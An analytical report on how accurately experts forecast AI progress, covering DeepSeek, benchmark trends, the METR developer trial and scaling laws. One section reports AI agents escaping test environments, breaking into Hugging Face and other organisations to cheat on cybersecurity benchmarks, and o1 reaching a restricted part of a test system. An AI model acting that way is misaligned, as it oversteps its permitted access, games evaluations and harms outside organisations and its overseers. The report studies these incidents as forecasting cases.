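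This comparison probably exaggerates the jump. Six tasks are a small sample, and UK AISI had timed few human experts on them. But the researchers limited how much text each model could process, which lowered the scores. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that the researchers could not calculate a time horizon.

UK AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, so the new models did not strictly prove a forecast wrong. A government that had planned around either doubling time would still have been too slow. The AI Digest respondents also underestimated cyber progress, as measured by the Cybench test. Epoch AI infers from the reasons some of them gave that they did not extend existing trends and expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores.

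### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers and that anyone could download. R1 scored 79.8% on a US mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before. A week after the release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

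Many American analysts had thought Chinese companies were well behind and that US limits on chip exports would keep them there. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that Chinese language models lagged American ones and depended heavily on American research and chips. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt put the American lead at two or three years. These estimates were mostly given in words or years rather than probabilities, so they have no Brier score.

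Forecasters had considered related questions. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of questions its compilers thought worth forecasting, includes how long an open-source model would take to match GPT-4 on MMLU. Meta, an American company, did this in July 2024. Because the question covered open models in general, a good forecast would have been little help in predicting whether a Chinese company could match a new American model within weeks.

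People who followed DeepSeek closely had less reason to be surprised. The company had previewed its reasoning model in November 2024 and released V3, the model on which it built R1, in December. Schmidt said that month, before R1 came out, that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months, and he named DeepSeek. Investors could have read about both models weeks before Nvidia's shares fell.

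Much of the shock came from the low reported cost. DeepSeek said V3's training run had cost about $5.6 million, and many people compared this with the total budgets of American companies. But the figure left out research, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, as DeepSeek's own paper shows. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Amodei argued that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older and that its low cost fitted the usual decline in prices, though he had reasons to play the result down because he was a competitor and supported export limits.

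R1 was also a poor test of the chip limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the October 2022 rules. The US government did not ban their sale to China until a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Critics of the limits reply that the shortage pushed DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently.

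The assumption that American AI was several years ahead of Chinese AI has held up badly. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites estimates that GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, was about four to seven months behind Anthropic's models in cybersecurity. The best American models have since improved suddenly, so the gap may now be wider.

### Agents that attacked outside systems

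Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can use. The system reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI then disclosed that its own models had left a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. A METR review later found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

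OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the earliest cases dated from April and that two of the organisations had not noticed. UK AISI described further unsanctioned actions by both companies' models during its own tests.

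Forecasters had considered events like the Hugging Face attack for years before it happened, although an OpenAI spokesperson called it "an unprecedented incident" in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance that, before 2033, someone would report an AI system independently gaining unauthorised access to another computer. In April 2025, the probability was 88% in Manifold's market *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*.

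However, they expected it to happen later. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) asked when an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment. In November 2025 the median answer was November 2028, with a 50% interval from April 2027 to January 2031. Anthropic's first cases came a year before that interval began, and the attack on Hugging Face came nine months before. If these incidents meet the question's terms, their surprisal was more than 2 bits. For forecasters who gave such an event a 95% chance of happening before 2033, the surprisal of it happening by then was only 0.07 bits.

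Between July and November 2025, the Metaculus median also moved four months in the wrong direction, from July 2028 to November 2028. But only 14 people had answered in July and 16 in November, so a few new answers could have moved the median by months.

An earlier group of forecasters probably expected harm from AI agents too soon. In mid-2023, 43 people answered the Metaculus question *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), shortly after the release of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal by itself. Their median date for the first report of significant real-world harm was May 2024, but the question was still unresolved about two years later.

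The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability to carry out the attack should not have surprised anyone, though it thought the exact details would have been hard to predict. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that frontier models could find unknown security flaws and break into realistic networks. These results are better evidence than a claim of foresight made after the event, but they only establish that models could do this, not how often they would do it without being asked.

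There had been smaller signs of that too. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model, given a broken cybersecurity exercise, got the answer through a part of the test system it was not meant to reach. UK AISI described a similar case, in which a model given an impossible task tried to get into the system testing it and set off a security alert.

### Had anyone asked about the developers' own tests?

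Lists of threats to AI companies often began with human attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) examined 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and graded a company's defences by the attackers they could stop, from amateurs to the most capable governments. Forecasting questions often had a similar focus. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* gave a 41% chance that one of four leading developers would disclose such a theft before 2027. The developer was the victim in that question, but the attacks on other organisations in July came from the developers' own tests.

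People had considered threats from AI models as well as from human enemies. Since 2023, OpenAI's list of risks had included models acting on their own. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario about rapid AI progress, gave probabilities that a company's internal models would take control of its computers or copy themselves to outside computers. The attack on Hugging Face also began with models escaping from a developer's test environment, but these probabilities did not cover an attack on another company.

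The wording of some questions also excluded tests. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires a deployed system, "not just a lab demo". This rule is reasonable because developers often stage demonstrations in which a model misbehaves without putting anyone at risk, but it may also exclude an AI that attacks a real company during a test. The Metaculus question about dates was broad enough to cover the incidents, but it did not mention developers' tests, and a forecaster could easily have answered it by thinking only about AI products already in use.

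METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) came closer. It warned that developing a powerful model and using it inside a company could endanger the public before any release. It recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities earlier, monitor internal use and improve security. METR gave no probability, however, and mainly treated tests as a protection, whereas in 2026 the tests themselves caused the harm.

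The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has a stronger claim to foresight. In April and June 2025, it ran exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at a leading AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the exercises showed monitoring and response were well behind what the models could do. IST wrote this account of its own exercises after the incidents, and the account does not say that the exercises included a test that attacked an outside company.

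IST also reports that in all the incidents, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. Testers had reason to turn filters off, because they can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to. A cybersecurity test therefore combined a capable model, instructions to break into something, and fewer safeguards than ordinary users encounter. Forecasters could have worked this out in 2025 without secret information, much as Martin and Bellinger anticipated an attack on Hawaii.

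Schelling complained that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. That only partly fits this case, because forecasters thought an AI would almost certainly break into another system eventually. But they did not ask how likely it was that a developer's cybersecurity test would reach a real organisation within the next year. Asking that would have suggested the precaution of checking whether test environments were really closed. Anthropic checked only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found three cases among about 141,000 test runs.

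## Are experts more often too slow or too fast?

People remember Pearl Harbor because the experts missed it, so a list of famous surprises tends to make experts look slow. Predictions of events that never happen are easier to forget. A few researchers have avoided this bias by collecting whole sets of old forecasts and scoring every one.

### Scoring whole sets of forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, scored what writers in the 1990s expected of military technology in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. One statement was that soldiers would have a robotic ground vehicle for scouting.

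Ten senior US Army scientists independently rated the statements in the fields they knew, so each statement got between four and ten ratings. A statement scored 1 if some country had by then tested and qualified a complete system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally. Partly correct statements scored a fraction of a point. Where the raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the raters who knew the field best.

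The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Statements about weapons for hitting visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the forecasters were too slow. A forecast for 2020 counts as correct even if the technology arrived in 2005, so every miss is a forecast that was too fast, except for a few statements that something would not exist. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "it is possible, if research succeeds" into "it will be available", which may have made some forecasts look rasher than they were. They did not count new technologies that nobody had predicted. They considered this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since a country that fails to anticipate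 a weapon may face an enemy who has it.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a test that can catch errors in both directions. As Kott and Perconti describe it, a forecast succeeded only if its error was within 30% of the predicted wait, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. By this standard, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods did. The stricter test probably explains much of the gap between 14% and Kott and Perconti's 0.76.

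Fye and colleagues found that forecasters predicted events too late about as often as too early. This comparison presumably leaves out predicted events that never happened, which would add to the forecasts that were too early. Experts named the most events that eventually occurred, but quantitative methods were better at predicting the date.

An older list of forecasts was too optimistic overall. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. If "very likely" means at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were correct. Albright suggested that this was because computers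 were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

### A government forecast from 1937

In 1937 a committee led by the sociologist William Ogburn wrote *Technological Trends and National Policy* for the US government. It picked out thirteen inventions that might soon have large social effects:

- the mechanical cotton picker
- air conditioning
- plastics
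- the photoelectric cell
- artificial fibres made from cellulose
- synthetic rubber
- prefabricated houses
- television
- facsimile transmission
- the automobile trailer
- petrol made from coal
- aircraft that could climb and land steeply
- tray agriculture (growing crops in trays of nutrient solution)

Most of these became important. Television and air conditioning changed how Americans lived, and the cotton picker helped push millions of farm workers out of the South. Tray agriculture and petrol from coal remained marginal in the United States. The list would score well under Kott and Perconti's method.

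But the list omitted nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and electronic computers, all of which were in use within about a decade. The committee had some excuse for missing nuclear energy and radar, since fission was not discovered until December 1938 and the British were keeping their radar secret. But Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, and Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in the early 1930s.

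The committee's reasoning helps explain the gaps in its list. It estimated that an invention takes about 30 years on average to go from its origins to its social effects, which should give governments time to prepare. All thirteen inventions it listed already existed in some form. But fission went from discovery to Hiroshima in under seven years because a government at war paid for it. The committee's judgments about existing inventions were sound, but anyone who took the list as complete would have been unprepared for the most important weapons of the next war.

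### Computers, cars and radiologists

AI researchers were once famous for expecting too much. In a 1957 lecture prepared with Allen Newell, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. In 1996, a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s.

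In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would, within 20 years, be capable of doing any work a man could do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later denied having said it.

The famous predictions were more optimistic than the views of the field as a whole. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near AI. Almost none expected machines with adult human intelligence in less than 20 years, and the rest were split fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

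Predictions about driverless cars were also too early. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Neither happened. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several cities, but these were still a tiny share of American driving.

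Forecasters could learn little about safety from early demonstrations of self-driving cars. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a car that drives itself for thousands of miles without trouble could still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

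Hinton's narrower claim has proved more accurate, since AI now matches radiologists on some kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis. If AI makes scans quicker to read, doctors may order more of them. Hinton was an expert on neural networks but had no particular knowledge of how hospitals work.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

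Hinton and Musk were predicting systems that did not yet exist. In early 2025, METR asked experts to predict something that seems much easier, the effect of tools already on sale. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 software developers, whom METR paid $150 an hour. The developers had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

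The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, that would take up to about two hours.
2. The developer estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. The researchers assigned each task at random to "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed".
4. The developer did the work, usually recording the screen, and reported the time it took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

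When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers had defined the tasks beforehand, so they could not appear more productive with AI just by writing longer code or splitting up their work.

The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They gave the experts details of the design and paid them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

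| | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| **Measured over 246 tasks** | **19% longer** |

A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, while the machine-learning experts had expected 62. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they were wrong about the direction of AI's effect.

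The experts had reason to expect a speedup. In earlier experiments, developers with AI finished set tasks 21% or 56% faster, though the larger figure came from writing a very basic web server. The developers in METR's trial knew their code well, and the AI lacked much of that knowledge. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Screen recordings showed that they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its work.

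Sixteen developers are a small group, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. But even 2% longer is far from every one of the forecasts. It's harder to say how widely the result applies. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might speed up even these developers.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial did not give a clear answer. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

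The true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR's lower pay of $50 an hour probably put others off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI halved the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and made no difference to the other six, it would save 20% of the total time. But if the developer submitted only those six, the trial would measure no saving.

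METR (2026) believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. If the speedup has since reached the 38% that machine-learning experts forecast for early 2025, their forecast was perhaps a year or two too early.

Self-reports can't settle the question, since the developers in the first trial got even the sign of the effect wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

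### Too slow on capability, too fast on effects?

The trial is consistent with the hypothesis that experts underestimate what AI models can do and overestimate the effects of those capabilities. Radiology and the laboratory trial with novices also fit this hypothesis. In the laboratory trial, LLMs helped novices much less than forecasters expected, although models had already matched virologists on a written test.

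The first half of the hypothesis holds mainly for recent years. In 1965 Simon thought machines would soon be able to do any job, which was much too fast, and company leaders have since announced some capabilities too early. Simon's forecast also contradicts the second half, because he was roughly right about employment. He expected people to stay employed because they would keep an advantage at some kinds of work.

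AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Revenue has continued to beat forecasts in 2026. According to Todd, even the AI 2027 scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected, since he now thinks his prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 could be too high.

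AI companies' revenue can beat forecasts without much effect on the wider economy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion at the end of 2025, equal to about 0.1% of US GDP, and some of that revenue came from abroad. Forecasters could be off by half about revenue and still be right that AI would hardly show up in GDP.

Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right, so strictly speaking this is no evidence that they were too fast. But many of them had also expected weaker models, and would probably have predicted larger effects had they known how capable the models would become. They may have underestimated the models' capabilities and overestimated the effects of those capabilities, with the two errors cancelling out. The biology forecasts support this suspicion, since estimates of epidemic risk stayed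 low even after a model had matched expert virologists.

The economist Paul David found that electricity raised productivity in American factories mainly in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. The effects lagged because owners had to redesign their factories around small electric motors before they got most of the benefit. If AI is similar, its effects could be large later even if they are small today.

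AI research may be an exception, because the people who build a model can use it at once. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

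This was more than some well-informed people had expected. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If AI caused just over half of the extra speed, it would account for a speedup of roughly 1.4 or 1.5 times, still above Greenblatt's range.

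The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with AI, but METR's first trial had shown this kind of belief to be unreliable.

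The number of people who have to change what they do may predict forecasters' errors better than whether the forecast is about a capability or an effect. An AI company can start using its own model the day training ends, and a customer can buy a subscription in minutes. No one had to adopt anything for the agents to break into outside systems. Forecasters were too slow on all of these. A hospital, by contrast, has to change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes before it can do without radiologists. This pattern comes from a handful of cases examined after the fact, so it may not last.

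Technologies that require a lot of building also tend to arrive later than experts expect. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but were too optimistic about renewable hydrogen and carbon capture, both of which need expensive plants. Kott and Perconti's forecasters likewise did worse on weapons and vehicles than on information technology.

Kott later told a committee of the US National Academies that surprise usually comes from when and how a technology is deployed, rather than from the technology itself (National Academies, *Futures Thinking and Forecasting Technology Surprise*, 2026). That describes the agents' attacks well, but not the recent results in mathematics, where the capability itself was the surprise.

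In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Nothing on that scale happened in the first year, but the forecast runs until 2030.

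## Why is AI progress hard to foresee?

Part of AI progress is easy to foresee. Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. They measure its errors by the loss, which is the average surprisal of the tokens that actually come next, usually calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. The loss falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power (compute) and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. In a simple version,

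L = (c/N)ᵃ

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and c and a are constants that researchers fit to the data. If a is 0.05, a model ten times larger has a loss about 11% lower. According to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, such curves have held across more than seven orders of magnitude. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute.

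But a forecaster who knows a model's loss doesn't know which tasks the model can perform. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. If a model went from guessing those digits at random to getting every one right, its loss would fall by about 0.000003 bits per token, which is too small a change to see on a graph.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared AI progress to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Their clearest example of an ability that is hard to predict was three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

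They also argued that developers may not know what a model can do even after training it, because people can ask it about anything. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss any subject. This helps explain why nobody asks forecasters about some important abilities that nobody has thought of testing.

### How steady progress can look sudden

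A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so it usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Log-odds have no such limits. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a model starts at 2% and its log-odds rise by one unit each period.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% | 89% |
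| Gain in points | | 3 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 22 | 14 |

Ability rises at a constant rate throughout, but the scores seem to barely rise and then jump. A forecaster in period 3 who expects another 8 points each period will predict 29% for period 5, when the score will be 53%. Near the top of the scale, the same method gives predictions that are too high. A forecaster in period 6 who expects another 22 points will predict 97% for period 7, when the score will be 89%.

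Todd made the first of these mistakes. He writes that he had treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, and hadn't fully appreciated that it is as large as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% equals one from 10% to about 18%, so his rule of treating doublings as equal works well for low scores. It fails for high ones, because a score of 60% can't double.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a curve of this shape to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In their formula, a model's score depends on the difference between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope that varies by benchmark. They warn that the difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate because most models still score near the bottom.

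Low scores are also imprecise. A model that can answer 2% of a certain kind of question has a 13% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, and one that can answer 0.1% has a 90% chance. The two models are three periods apart in the table above, but both could score zero.

Tasks with many steps produce an even sharper change. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, and the number of steps it has an even chance of completing in a row rises from about seven to 69. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that one mistake ruins the task. A model that corrects its mistakes will do better.

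### Are emergent abilities real?

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and listed dozens of examples. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, so GPT-3's developers had mistaken a lack of scale for a design flaw.

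Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

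Exact-match scoring counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability of about pᴸ. For three-digit answers with one token per digit, GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% would correspond to a much smaller rise per digit, from 43% to 93%. This calculation treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not really true. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked smooth. When they gave the small models more test questions, they found that those models did slightly better than chance. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing strict enough metrics.

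A model that is right 8% of the time is still of little use to someone who needs a correct sum, so usefulness can jump even if ability improves gradually. A smoother measure helps forecasters only if they can use it to predict that jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six of their tasks the loss improved while accuracy was still close to chance, but they couldn't tell from this at what model size accuracy would rise sharply. They also pointed out that some jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is not a long string.

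Later work found jumps that smoother metrics don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. On two large multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level. This was true for accuracy, the probability the models gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score.

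Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. For each question, they measured how closely models' scores followed training compute. On one science benchmark, the raw probability models gave the correct answer followed compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the probability was measured relative to the other options, and it fell further for accuracy.

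Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 5% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, while a larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The correct answer's probability has doubled, but the larger model chooses the wrong answer. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options will change too. The Brier score, a continuous metric, did not solve this problem, which weakens the 2023 suggestion that using a continuous metric is enough.

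Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others it jumped, fell, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small differences in how researchers set up a test also mattered. Results on a commonsense quiz followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another. Lourie and colleagues used models from only two projects, and they think better techniques might make the results more predictable.

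Chance also makes AI progress hard to foresee. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced the last layer of each with different random values, and retrained them all on the same mixture of news and MMLU questions. The copies split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure. When they repeated the experiment with a model three times larger, nearly all the copies learned the format.

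This means a sudden jump can come from a gradual change in the odds. If 30% of models trained at one size learn a skill and 60% do at the next size up, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of finding the skill only in the larger model and a 12% chance of finding it only in the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues used small models, so it is unclear how much this kind of luck affects the largest ones. Few developers could afford to train a frontier model many times to find out.

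Accuracy on benchmarks is sometimes predictable. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tried to describe accuracy on many benchmarks with a single formula, using models trained with 48 different budgets. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accepts that accuracy often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments like these, but says the curve frequently fails for real models, whose developers train them in different ways.

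By 2026, both sides had turned out to be partly right. Strict metrics explain many of the jumps, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later studies that careful metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. It also describes evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they have the same loss. This is useful inside a company but helps outsiders much less, because they rarely know the loss and developers change the data from one model to the next.

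Those who still claim that an ability is emergent now need stronger evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether the jump in performance remains under other metrics and prompts, and when easy and hard questions are scored separately. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, but only in small models.

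### New methods and changes of pace

Scaling laws describe what happens when developers scale up an existing method, but they don't predict new methods. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which do better when they use more compute on each answer. A curve based on training compute doesn't account for this improvement.

o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to a reported 24% within weeks. That is a gain of 2.7 units of log-odds, nearly three periods' progress in the table above, so the limits of the percentage scale explain only part of the surprise.

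After o3, some forecasters expected too much. Epoch AI found in a post that before o3 came out, the AI Digest respondents' median for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. Their overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. The post's author had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was reasonable. He later decided he had given too much weight to one sudden improvement.

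Progress had probably already sped up before reasoning models appeared. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' ability over time, and the fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar speedup, about 90%, for Epoch's Capabilities Index, which uses the same method.

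A change like this is much easier to see afterwards. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has really sped up, and the method detects every real acceleration, a positive result should raise that probability to only about 40%. The actual change of 1.95 times would also have fallen below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set for detecting an acceleration.

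Todd faced this problem in early 2025. He did not know whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but such a forecast falls well short if the faster trend continues. A forecast halfway between Ho and colleagues' two rates would be about six months behind after two years. By their conversion from ability to time horizon, the actual horizon would then be about 3.5 times the predicted one.

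### Old figures and private ones

When something grows quickly, even a recent figure can be a poor starting point for a forecast. The AI Digest survey's starting figure for AI companies' revenue was too low because the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. For a respondent who expected revenue to triple in 2025, the old figure caused just under a third of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

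The respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Of those who gave an 80% interval, only 58% gave one that included the actual result, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks.

Other figures are unavailable to outsiders. A company knows how its next model performs before anyone else does, and it often keeps the size of the training run secret. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined public records for 62 models. The records had no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026. They had estimates for all 35 models that anyone can download, but none of those had a METR time horizon, which left only seven models with both figures.

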